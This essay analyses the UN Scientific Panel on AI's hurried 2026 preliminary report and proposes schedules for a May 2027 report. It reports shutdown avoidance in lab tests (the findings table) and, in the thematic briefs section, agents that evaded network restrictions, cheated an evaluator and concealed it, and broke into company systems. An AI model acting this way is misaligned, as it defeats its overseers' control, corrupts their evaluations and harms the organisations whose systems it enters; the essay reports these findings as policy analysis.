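Each of these signs can have causes other than a deadline. A subject may get one paragraph because hardly anyone has studied it, and authors who have years to write also play down their disagreements. It therefore helps to ask whether more time would have prevented each fault.

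The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is a good document to try this on because the panel wrote it in a hurry and the UN has published transcripts of the co-chairs discussing how they did it. Software produced the transcripts, so quotations from them may contain small errors.

### What the Panel found

The report has 58 numbered pages, nine of them references. After a three-page summary, the Panel sets out eight general findings and then goes through seven domains, from the science of AI to its governance. The Panel is more certain of some findings than of others.

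| Subject | Finding | How firmly the Panel puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months | As a measurement. Progress in general "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating" |
| Concentration | The United States has 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15% | As a recent estimate |
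| Control | In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down | Firmly. There are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will obey |
| Benefits | Systems built for one task bring measurable gains in health, education, farming and science | Firmly, but only with trained staff, good infrastructure and local adaptation |
| Languages | AI works well in only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages | Firmly |
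| Jobs | Employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect | No clear conclusion |
| Biological attacks | AI is lowering the expertise needed | The extent of the risk remains "poorly understood" |

The Panel is at its best when it explains a single study. An education minister can learn more from its account of one experiment in Türkiye than from a general warning about overreliance. Among nearly a thousand secondary school students, an ordinary chatbot improved results in mathematics practice by 48 per cent, and a version that gave guided hints improved them by 127 per cent. In a later test, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had had no AI. The guided version reduced this harm.

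### Time: 120 days, about six weeks of writing

After the General Assembly's resolution of 26 August 2025, the UN took applications until the end of October and received more than 2,600, according to its *FAQ* on the Panel. The Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026. They first met on 3 March and published their first report on 1 July, 120 days later.

The report came 309 days after the resolution, and the members did not meet until 189 of those days had passed. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, a critique that appeared a week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the Panel serves a political calendar it does not control. They are right, but the date of the Global Dialogue is only part of the problem. Governments and UN officials took longer to choose the experts than the 120 days they left them to do the work.

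The members had even less time for writing. Bengio, one of the Panel's co-chairs, told the General Assembly on 19 June that the Panel had agreed on the report's structure and scope at a three-day meeting in Madrid in April, with less than three months left (transcript in United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The members met in person only that once, though they held more than 60 meetings online. Maria Ressa told reporters at the launch that they had written the report in "about a month and a half", according to a United Nations transcript.

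The members organised themselves sensibly given how little time they had. They formed seven working groups, one for each domain, and any member could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings. A smaller editorial group met weekly to take urgent decisions.

### Coverage: seven domains in 18 pages

The report touches on opportunities, risks and impacts, as the Panel's mandate requires. Its seven domains share 18 pages, including case studies and charts, an average of about two and a half pages each. One domain has the environment in its title but covers it in a single bullet point. The Panel acknowledges in the summary that it concentrates on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks.

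Tucker and colleagues think that the Panel gives too much prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and too little to the everyday harms of existing systems, and that these emphases mirror the research interests of some prominent members. The page count does not support the complaint about everyday harms, because disinformation, human rights, children's safety and neglected languages take up at least as much of the report as loss of control and cyberattacks.

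Their other complaint, that the Panel does not explain its ranking, is stronger. Bengio told the General Assembly that the whole Panel had picked the seven themes as the most pressing for policy, but this does not explain why it chose them. The report does draw on the members' own work. At least nine members appear as authors in the reference list, and a full page on why fluent text is easier to produce than accurate text adapts an article that one of them co-wrote. Expert panels commonly cite their own members, and a short deadline probably encourages this, because people turn first to the work they know.

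The Panel also sometimes strays from its instruction not to prescribe policy. Members write that legal incentives "are needed" to make companies build safer systems, and that the most urgent shift in governance is from moderating content to regulating the design of systems. They also call a platform based at the UN "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists. The idea may be good, but a UN body looks partial when it recommends the UN, and a reader from outside the UN might well have spotted this.

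### Evidence: very recent, but hastily checked

The Panel's evidence was unusually recent. Ressa said that the figures run through May. The latest of the 386 references is a news article of 1 June, 30 days before publication, compared with a gap of 55 days for the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, as the Panel reports, it would have grown by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.2 between 1 June and the opening of the Dialogue.

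Parts of the report were still out of date almost immediately. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. It lifted the order after 18 days, on the night before the report's launch, and a reporter asked the co-chairs about it. The report has a page on the dangerous hacking abilities of an earlier Mythos model but doesn't mention the suspension. Its test scores are also out of date. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports that its newest public model scored 74.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools.

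A bigger concern is where the evidence comes from. The Panel warns that companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, but Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel's own claims about capabilities rely on evidence from developers or groups close to them. This criticism is a little harsh when applied to the doubling times, which come from METR, a research group that tests AI models but does not sell them.

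It fits other passages better. The Panel writes that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code, citing only a blog post by Google's chief executive. It also credits an unnamed health assistant with 93 per cent diagnostic accuracy, against 85 per cent for a "foreign solution". The source is a trade magazine's article about a product from the Russian company Sber. More time would not have produced independent tests of these systems, but the Panel could have said in a few words that the figures came from the companies.

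Several small errors are better evidence of haste:

- The Panel states that AI tools have brought gains in education where teachers were well prepared. Its source is a 2017 study of a programme that gave children laptops.
- For the claim that synthetic media make it harder to recognise authentic content, it cites a paper on whether coding models memorise their training data. The same sentence appears again 11 pages later with a suitable source.
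- Two references have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one must be wrong.
- According to the summary, over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the chapter on economics, the figure is roughly 60 per cent, applies only to the United States and starts from 1940.
- The Panel describes a "1,000% surge" in monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser, from 20 or 30 to 423. That is an increase of at least 1,300 per cent.

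None of these errors changes a main finding. Such errors are to be expected when seven groups' drafts are combined into one text in a few weeks. A fact-checker could have found most of them in a few days, and so could anyone who wants to discredit the Panel.

### Disagreement: visible in economics, missing on loss of control

In a disclaimer near the front, the members describe the report as a "broad consensus" and add that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Tucker and colleagues shorten this to "no member endorses every point", which is stronger, since the original leaves open that some members agree with everything. They object that the Panel's members have smoothed over scientific disagreement, although their mandate includes documenting it.

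At the June briefing, the European Union and the United Kingdom had asked about disagreements. Bengio answered that the members had worried in Madrid about one person holding up the whole report, so they agreed that nobody would have a veto. At the end, each member could approve or reject the complete text, and the report would record any rejection, but nobody rejected it.

This rule deals well with last-minute objectors, who have troubled the IPCC. It handles partial disagreement less well, because a member who doubts only one passage is unlikely to reject the whole report. Ressa told the Assembly that members could also record that they did not support a particular wording, and that such dissent "stays visible". It may be visible inside the Panel, but the published text does not attribute any disagreement to members.

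The Panel reports disputes between other researchers unevenly. On the economy, it cites one estimate that puts AI's contribution to productivity below 1 per cent over ten years and others that put the increase in output at 5 to 7 per cent. It also describes a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold while wages collapse, and explains that the forecasts differ mainly because of assumptions about adoption and new work. On loss of control, the Panel describes the risk and the lack of reliable safeguards but does not mention that some experts consider the worst scenarios implausible. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report recorded both views.

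The deadline was probably one reason. Ressa said that the most contested findings needed the most negotiation, and that members had about a month to argue everything out. But getting 40 people to agree on wording usually takes longer than describing two positions side by side, so a group short of time has good reason to leave a disagreement in the text.

### Outside review: none on record

The Panel mentions no outside reviewers in its account of its work. It describes the report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which is still to come. Bengio told the General Assembly that the Panel might set up a way to consult people beyond its members. The report's readers inside the UN system included three people from the United Nations University, who helped with editing and drafting, and nine rapporteurs from UN agencies and departments.

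The lack of outside review is the clearest effect of the deadline, since outsiders read drafts of both the IPCC's reports and the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Even a one-week review would have taken a sixth of the Panel's writing time.

The UK's delegate asked in June whether the Panel would publish its methodology and how it had divided the drafting between members and others. Ressa replied that drafting was collective, but during the session neither co-chair answered the question about publication.

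Tucker and colleagues also found it unclear whether governments could filter the Panel's text, as they do with the IPCC's summaries. The resolution does not provide for this, and according to the UN's FAQ, the Panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval."

Funding and private interests are harder to judge from outside. The Panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for their support but does not state amounts or conditions. Members must disclose their interests, but the report does not include their declarations. Tucker and colleagues see this as a reason to publish the details, not as evidence that anyone has captured the Panel. They have connections of their own. Dignum belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and the website that published the critique has received money from the Omidyar Network.

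### The launch: bolder than the text, with one exception

The United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) gives the official text of Secretary-General Guterres's opening remarks at the launch. The table compares the report with statements from the day of the launch and from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page.

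| Source | Statement | In the report |
|---|---|---|
| Guterres | "The science is here. We can no longer say we did not know." | A list of seven areas in which the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions |
| Guterres | "Do not wait." | Governments must act on too little evidence or risk acting too late |
| Ressa | The pace of progress "is accelerating" | "Potentially accelerating" in one chapter, accelerating "in some areas" in the summary |
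| Ressa | The content is "the minimum we all agree on" | No member has to endorse every point |
| Web page | Safeguards "cannot keep pace" with capabilities | Governance frameworks "are not keeping pace" |
| Bengio | Progress could stall or continue exponentially, and nobody knows which | One expected path, towards systems that improve themselves |

Guterres went furthest beyond the report's text. Governments can say that they did not know how AI will affect employment, because the Panel does not know either. His advice not to wait is a political judgement he is entitled to make, and he left the room before the co-chairs spoke, out of respect for the Panel's independence. But many people will remember his words as the Panel's conclusion.

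Ressa's remark about the pace matters less, because elsewhere in the report the Panel cites measurements that show acceleration. Her description of the report as a minimum on which everyone agrees is more misleading. She used it to argue that the findings are "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A reader who believes this will treat every sentence as cautious and unanimous, but the disclaimer contradicts the claim of unanimity.

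At the press conference, Bengio was more cautious about AI's future than the report. He said the report "really hammers" the uncertainty, but it gives it little emphasis. Its section on possible trajectories lists what to expect in the short, medium and long term, ending with "exponential acceleration of the technology". The section mentions shortages of energy and data as obstacles but describes no scenario in which progress levels off. Bengio's answers are therefore useful alongside the report for anyone briefing a minister.

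Both co-chairs refused to recommend policies, although reporters asked several times. Bengio said that mixing evidence with preferences distorts the evidence, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example.

### What the Panel put off

It is a little unclear whether the July report counts as the Panel's first annual report. The FAQ calls it the "inaugural annual report", and the Panel's web page calls the 2027 report the "next" annual report, but Bengio told the General Assembly that the first would come in 2027. The UN may therefore have met its obligation to produce a report every year, or postponed it.

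The only promise with a date is the report due in May 2027. The members plan thematic briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, and possibly on space, quantum technology, the law and financial markets. The subject of their first brief, the security incident involving AI agents, was not on the list. Responding to events is a good use of the briefs, but it delays the ones on the environment and child safety.

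### Was it right to publish on time?

The Panel had to present a report at the Dialogue, and Bengio said it was clear from the beginning that the report could not be comprehensive. The members chose to publish what they could, call it preliminary and list what they did not know. Otherwise, governments would have held the UN's first meeting on AI governance without the scientific panel they had created to inform it. Estonia and El Salvador, which chaired the Dialogue, were counting on the findings for its discussions, and South Korea's delegate asked to see the report beforehand so delegations could prepare.

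This defence is convincing on the date and the label, but less so on the report's breadth. The label applies to the whole document, so readers cannot tell a well-tested finding from one that rests on a press article. The Panel could also have covered less. The 2026 International AI Safety Report was only five months old, and Ressa said that the Panel had relied on it for the risks of AI. The Panel could have summarised that material briefly, spent its six weeks on what the other report leaves out, such as languages, unequal access and the environment, and perhaps had a few chapters reviewed. But governments had created the Panel to cover both opportunities and risks, so it would have found it hard to leave out either in its first report.

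With more time, the panel would have fixed the citation errors and the mismatches between summary and chapters, and outside review would have been possible. The panel would probably also have covered the thinner domains in more depth. Two extra months would have been enough for most of this, and the UN could have added them by appointing the members sooner, without moving the Dialogue.

More time for the panel would not have filled the gaps in the research. Bengio told reporters that economists need a year or two to collect and analyse employment data. There is also little evidence from poorer countries because few people have studied AI there. More time would not have given outsiders access to companies' models or brought military AI within the panel's mandate either.

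The remaining faults come from choices that take little time to change. The Panel could have explained its priorities on one page and published the declarations of interest it already requires from members. Rating its confidence in every finding would have taken longer, but members could have rated the dozen or so in the summary. A panel that omits these things from a report written in 120 days may well omit them again when given 300, unless governments or its own members insist on including them.

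## Protecting the findings, with a worked schedule for May 2027

Most of the trouble in the cases so far came late, when authors were short of time and officials wanted something from the text. Organisers can prevent some of it by agreeing on a few rules before the pressure starts. Each rule has a drawback, usually lost days, and the UN Panel has few to spare. The second Global Dialogue opens on 3 May 2027, 306 days after the Panel's first report and 148 days after 6 December 2026.

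### Announcing the release date and keeping to it

A government that cannot change a report may still be able to choose when it comes out. US law requires a national climate assessment at least every four years but does not set a date. In 2018 the Trump administration published the second volume of the fourth assessment, the work of 13 federal agencies, on 23 November, the Friday after Thanksgiving, when many Americans are travelling or shopping. People had expected the report in December. Officials said they wanted it out before the UN climate conference in Katowice and a large meeting of earth scientists. Critics suspected that the White House hoped nobody would notice it.

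Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. A scientist who helped run the assessment said there had been no interference with its content. If the aim was to bury the report, it failed, because the odd date itself drew coverage and many newspapers put the findings on their front pages. Announcing the date months earlier would have prevented the suspicion.

Statistics offices face the same temptation every month, since figures on jobs or prices can embarrass a government. Under the UK's code of practice, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Short guide to Code of Practice Standard Three*, departments publish a 12-month release calendar and give the exact date and time four weeks ahead where possible. Statistics usually come out at 9.30 in the morning. To move a date, a department needs its senior statistician's agreement and must promptly explain why. Under its *Release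 practice policy* (2026), the culture department, DCMS, first announces a window of one or two months and names the day later. A panel that cannot tell a year ahead when its review will finish could do the same.

US agencies must publish 36 statistics, which the government labels principal economic indicators, on set dates, according to Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)*. The rule, Statistical Policy Directive No. 3, dates from 1985. In 2025, a government shutdown delayed the first estimate of third-quarter gross domestic product from late October to 23 December, although BEA, the agency that publishes it, had once described its yearly schedule as "immutable".

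Fixed publication dates do little to protect the people who produce the figures. On 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau published a weak jobs report on schedule. The UN Panel's members are in a somewhat similar position, because the General Assembly may decide on the Panel's future a few months after its next report.

The main drawback of a fixed date is that authors can't wait until they are ready. Statisticians can manage this because they publish the same tables each time and correct them later. An assessment panel has to decide in advance what it will leave out if the work runs late.

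### Limiting early access and political comment

Ministers want to see awkward figures before journalists ask about them, and the UK allows this within limits. The *Pre-release Access to Official Statistics Order 2008* sets a maximum of 24 hours for early access. DSIT, the science department, gives ministers and officials access only once the statistics are final, when it is too late to ask for changes. The business department publishes the job titles of everyone who had early access, according to its statement on the order. The Cabinet Office's *Review of pre-release access to official statistics* examined the arrangement after its first year, and the government kept it. The Office for National Statistics ended early access to its own figures in 2017.

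American agencies are stricter about who sees the numbers. BEA let no policy official outside the agency review its estimates, though the President received the main ones early through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers. The directive told members of the executive branch to wait 60 minutes after a release before commenting. In its *Comment in Response to 84 FR 14682* (2019), the American Economic Association called this delay critical because it let markets easily tell objective figures from political comment.

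The rule depends on the restraint of the person with the most to gain from breaking it. On 1 June 2018 Trump tweeted that he was looking forward to the jobs figures, 69 minutes before they came out, and traders guessed correctly that they were good. In 2024 the Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* changed when officials may comment, but a timing rule can't stop a president from hinting at the figures before their release.

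The UN Panel could adopt versions of both limits. South Korea, which asked to see the first report beforehand, now co-chairs the Dialogue with Saint Kitts and Nevis and may well ask again. The Panel could send the finished text to all governments at the same time, a day or two before the launch, and publish the list of recipients. Delaying political comment would be even easier. Secretary-General Guterres spoke before the co-chairs at the launch in July 2026. His successor, who takes office on 1 January 2027, could speak an hour after them.

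### A provisional edition and a final one

The World Meteorological Organization publishes a report on the state of the global climate every year. Governments want it at the UN climate conference, which usually meets in November, before the year is over, so the organisation issues a provisional version for the conference and a final one the following spring. On 30 November 2023 it reported that the year's average temperature up to October had been about 1.40°C (±0.12°C) above the pre-industrial level. The final edition came out 110 days later and gave 1.45°C for the full year, with the same margin.

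This removes much of the pressure created by the meeting date, since an author who loses an argument in November knows another edition will follow in March. It works particularly well here because readers know exactly what is missing (two months of data) and roughly how much it could change the result.

An AI panel cannot be so precise, because a final edition might contradict the provisional one. The first edition will also get most of the attention, so a mistake in it may persist after it is corrected. The UN Panel called its entire first report preliminary. The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the report as a text the Panel will update progressively through the year. Readers would find a specific date more useful, along with a list of the findings the authors expect to revisit.

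Morse and colleagues proposed a more elaborate version before the Panel existed. Each of four working groups would publish a report, then an update six months later, first as a preliminary draft and then in final form. The experts would build the annual report for the Dialogue from these. Review would no longer fall entirely in the last weeks, but the four groups would have to produce eight documents a year on top of the annual report. The seven groups that the UN Panel formed would have to produce fourteen, which is a lot to ask of people with other jobs.

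### A review period that nobody can shorten

Outside review is the easiest step to cut because it comes near the end and readers can't tell from the text that it was skipped. The IPCC protects it with minimum comment periods that add up to 154 days. If the UN Panel had started an IPCC-style review on 6 December 2026 with a finished draft, it would still have been waiting for comments when the Dialogue opened.

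One round of outside review is more realistic, and six weeks would be sensible for a full report. At the doubling times the Panel reported, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3 in six weeks. The findings would be slightly out of date, but that is a smaller problem than the risk of sending 193 governments a text that no outsider has read.

The minimum review period has to be in the Panel's own rules, and someone other than the people under pressure should decide on exceptions. Because governments left the rules of procedure open, the members can add it themselves. They could, for example, require two thirds of the Panel to approve any shorter period and require the report to state the reason. This would not stop a determined majority, but few panels would want to explain in their own report why they had cut the review short.

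### Publishing disagreements and comments

Members have less reason to fight over wording on the last night if they know their objections will be published. Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions, including what counts as consensus and how it treats minority positions. They also want it to publish meeting summaries, submitted evidence and the authors' responses to expert feedback. Morse and colleagues suggested making it a norm to include every credible position on an issue, partly because this would help experts agree on a single report quickly.

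The Panel lets members record objections to particular wordings, so it could print the number of objections beside each main finding without lengthening the debate. Those numbers would be enough for most readers. Naming every objector might lead to fewer objections, because some members work for large technology companies and others work in countries where contradicting the government is risky.

Answering reviewers' comments takes longer. If one round of review brings in 2,000 comments and each reply takes ten minutes (both figures are guesses), the replies take about 333 hours. That is more than eight working weeks for one person, or one week for nine people. The IPCC's 1.5°C report drew 42,000 comments, so a panel should have extra staff ready before it invites comments worldwide.

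### Funding and the secretariat

Governments decided that voluntary contributions to the UN Panel must be public. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The article came out four days after the Panel had published a brief on an incident at OpenAI. The ties are not evidence that a donor changed the Panel's wording, and the brief was critical. But the Panel had to answer questions about its funding in the week when it wanted attention for its findings.

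Tucker and colleagues propose that donors pay into a common pool, so that nobody can match one government's money to one chapter. They also want a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when a member must step aside. Other bodies differ in how much they disclose. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of individual declarations, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a committee review them. Tucker's team recommends the European agency's approach, which would take the Panel's staff a few days because members already have to file declarations.

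Pooled funding can cause problems too. The IPCC has a common trust fund, and its member governments approve the budget by consensus, so a dispute over the timetable delayed the money for 2027. A pool for the UN Panel would need a rule that releases money for several years at once. Some donors may also give less if they cannot attach their name to a project.

The secretariat is a separate problem. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments did not want to place it in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on the wider group of UN bodies that work on AI. However, the United Nations says that the head of that office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, and that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Tucker and colleagues object that the office has its own policy mandate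 and ask for a clear firewall.

Their worry is reasonable even if everyone behaves well. The UN General Assembly used one paragraph to ask the Secretary-General to arrange support for both the Panel and the Dialogue, so officials who help the scientists may also need a report in time for their own meeting. A fully separate secretariat would need staff and money that the UN has not promised. As a cheaper safeguard, the Panel could keep a public log, starting with the first draft, of every change to the text proposed by non-members.

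### Thematic briefs between reports

Short papers reduce the pressure to squeeze a late result into the main report, as the Key Updates did for Bengio's earlier series. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, concerned AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks between May and July 2026. It reports that the agents got round network restrictions, communicated between runs that should have been separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

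The Panel published its brief on 21 September, seven to twelve weeks after the events ended, which is very fast for a UN body. The brief drew on disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR, and it did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or how soon it might happen. The Panel plans to post new versions at the same address and keep the old ones listed, which is good practice, as the dispute over the IPCC's chapter 8 showed.

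Speed has drawbacks here too. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The label "advance unedited version" shows that the text is unedited but not who reviewed the content. The launch showed small signs of haste, such as a quotation in the UN press release that contains the same sentence twice. The press release was also more dramatic than the cautious brief, and included the line "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

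Briefs can have summit deadlines too. This one was timed for the General Assembly's High-Level Week, which did no obvious harm because the subject was urgent in any case. But if every brief appears in the week of a big meeting, the briefs will be rushed just as the reports are.

### What the Panel owes in 2027

Before counting days, it helps to separate the Panel's obligations from other people's and from promises that it could still interpret.

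| Due | Who | What | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 May 2027 | UN Panel | One annual "summary report", presented at the Dialogue | Resolution of August 2025 |
| "In 2027" | UN Panel | Its first comprehensive report | UN announcement of July 2026 |
| Before the Compact review | Co-chairs of the Dialogue | Common understandings among governments on priorities for AI governance | Resolution of August 2025 |
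| Before the Compact review | Secretary-General | Progress report on the Global Digital Compact | Global Digital Compact |
| At any time | UN Panel | Thematic briefs, if it wants to write them | Resolution of August 2025 |

The second Dialogue's date is settled, and the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page confirms that the Panel's "next annual report" will inform the meeting. The UN seems to expect the annual report and the comprehensive report to be one document. But governments asked only for a yearly summary, and in its July announcement the UN promised the comprehensive report for 2027 without naming a month. The Panel can therefore meet its formal duty in May with a short document.

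The Panel doesn't have to produce anything specific for September, when governments begin the high-level review of the Compact. The United Nations expects the Panel's reports and briefs to feed into the review, but according to *Follow-up and review action 13*, the formal basis is the Secretary-General's progress report, and governments still have to agree on how the meeting will run. The scope of the review is also undecided. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, warns that a narrow review would only take stock of the Compact's own paragraphs. If the Panel tried to write for the review now, it would have to guess which questions the review will cover.

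The co-chairs of the second Dialogue have a harder job than their predecessors. In the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), Joris de Mooij recommends that they use the Panel's work as a scientific compass for their consultations, which they can do only if they receive it in time. The co-chairs of the first Dialogue met in July and finished their summary in September. A similar delay in 2027 would put the next summary in early July, about two months before the review.

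### One full report by 3 May

The schedule below counts back from the Dialogue and assumes that drafting begins on 6 December 2026. If the working groups started earlier, every extra day goes to drafting.

| Step | Days | Begins | Basis for the duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments read the report | 14 | 19 April | Assumption, close to the 12 and 13 days before the Paris and New Delhi summits |
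| Translation into the other five UN languages | 28 | 22 March | The UN's usual four weeks for processing meeting documents |
| Fact-checking and layout | 7 | 15 March | Assumption |
| Revision after review | 21 | 22 February | Assumption |
| One round of outside review | 42 | 11 January | The IPCC's minimum for a first draft |
| Drafting | 36 | 6 December | What is left |

The Panel would have 36 days, with the Christmas and new year holidays in the middle, to draft a report that is supposed to be comprehensive. It had about six weeks for its preliminary report. The translation estimate is also optimistic, because the UN's four weeks apply to documents of limited length, and the Panel's first report had 58 pages.

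To give the working groups 90 days for drafting, the Panel would have had to begin on 13 October 2026. Otherwise it has to take the days from other parts of the schedule.

| If the Panel drops | Days for drafting |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 |
| Outside review | 78 |
| Translation before the meeting | 64 |
| Nine of the 14 reading days | 45 |
| All three | 115 |

A panel short of time could easily end up cutting the review, because no other single cut frees as many days and governments would notice a missing translation or a late report at once. The last row is close to what happened in 2026, when the report came out five days before the Dialogue and named no outside reviewers.

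Even the complete plan would not meet the UN's rule for ordinary meeting documents. Authors should submit these documents ten weeks before a meeting, so that delegates have them in all six languages six weeks ahead. For 3 May, the deadline would be 22 February, when the Panel would only be starting its revisions.

If the report stops accepting new evidence when the draft goes to reviewers, it would be 112 days out of date when the Dialogue opens. At the Panel's doubling times, the length of tasks that AI can complete would have grown by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9 in that time. A dated note could cover the most important results from those 112 days.

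### A short report in April and a full one in August

The alternative is a report of perhaps 20 pages for the Dialogue and a full report before the review in September. The General Assembly's session opens that month, and governments may not hold the review in its first days, so the schedule uses a cautious deadline of 1 September, 269 days after 6 December.

| Step | Short report: days | Begins | Full report: days | Begins |
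|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 64 | 6 December | 122 | 6 December |
| Outside review | 28 | 8 February | 56 | 7 April |
| Revision | 14 | 8 March | 28 | 2 June |
| Fact-checking and layout | 7 | 22 March | 7 | 30 June |
| Translation | 21 | 29 March | 28 | 7 July |
| Governments read the report | 14 | 19 April | 28 | 4 August |
| Meeting | | 3 May | | 1 September |

Eight weeks is the IPCC's normal review period for a first draft, and the UK government took 20 days to publish translations of the summary of the first International AI Safety Report. The four weeks for translating the full report follow the UN's norm. The other durations in the schedule are assumptions. The most debatable is the four-week review of the short report, which is shorter than any of the IPCC's minimum review periods. That seems defensible for a 20-page report but would not be for a 60-page one.

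The 122 days for drafting the full report overlap with work on the short one. If all 40 members worked on the short report until it was ready for translation, pausing only while reviewers had it, they would have 37 days left for the full report, one more than under the single-report plan. The plan works only if a small group writes the short report while the other members continue with their chapters. The editorial group that met weekly in 2026 could write it, perhaps with ten members. The group would need the authority to decide what to include, because there would be no time to consult seven working groups on every paragraph.

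The short report should mostly cover what has changed since July 2026 and a few subjects that the Dialogue's co-chairs choose. It would leave out the background chapters, most of the case studies and any domain where the evidence has changed little. Some governments will be disappointed to find nothing on their main concern, so a list of the postponed subjects, with the August date beside each, would help. Letting the co-chairs suggest subjects makes the report more useful at the Dialogue, but the Panel should reserve some pages for findings that nobody asked for.

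The full report would come too late for the Dialogue and the AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June. More seriously, it might also come too late for the consultations on priorities, if the co-chairs conclude them by early summer. Governments would then have agreed on priorities before reading the Panel's complete assessment. The report's evidence would be 147 days old on 1 September, which at the same doubling times means growth by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3.

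The Panel could soften this by publishing the draft of the full report on 7 April, when the review begins, with a clear label on every page. Delegates would have it nearly four weeks before the Dialogue, and the final version would follow in August, much as the meteorologists do. Journalists and lobbyists might quote the draft as if it were finished, as they did with the IPCC's draft of October 1995. The Panel would also have to publish a list of changes in August, which it should do anyway.

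Some dates in the schedule clash with holidays. The review of the short report would run from 8 February to 8 March, starting two days after Lunar New Year and coinciding almost exactly with Ramadan. Reviewers in much of Asia, the Middle East and North Africa would have the least time then, so the Panel should contact them in December and accept comments chapter by chapter. Translators would receive the final text on Easter Monday.

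Neither plan has any slack, so the Panel needs to set a rule for delays before anyone knows whose chapter will be late. Under the two-report plan, the rule can be that any passage not ready for reviewers on 8 February moves to the August edition, and the review keeps its 28 days. The single-report plan has no August edition, so a late chapter would have to wait for 2028 or go out without review.
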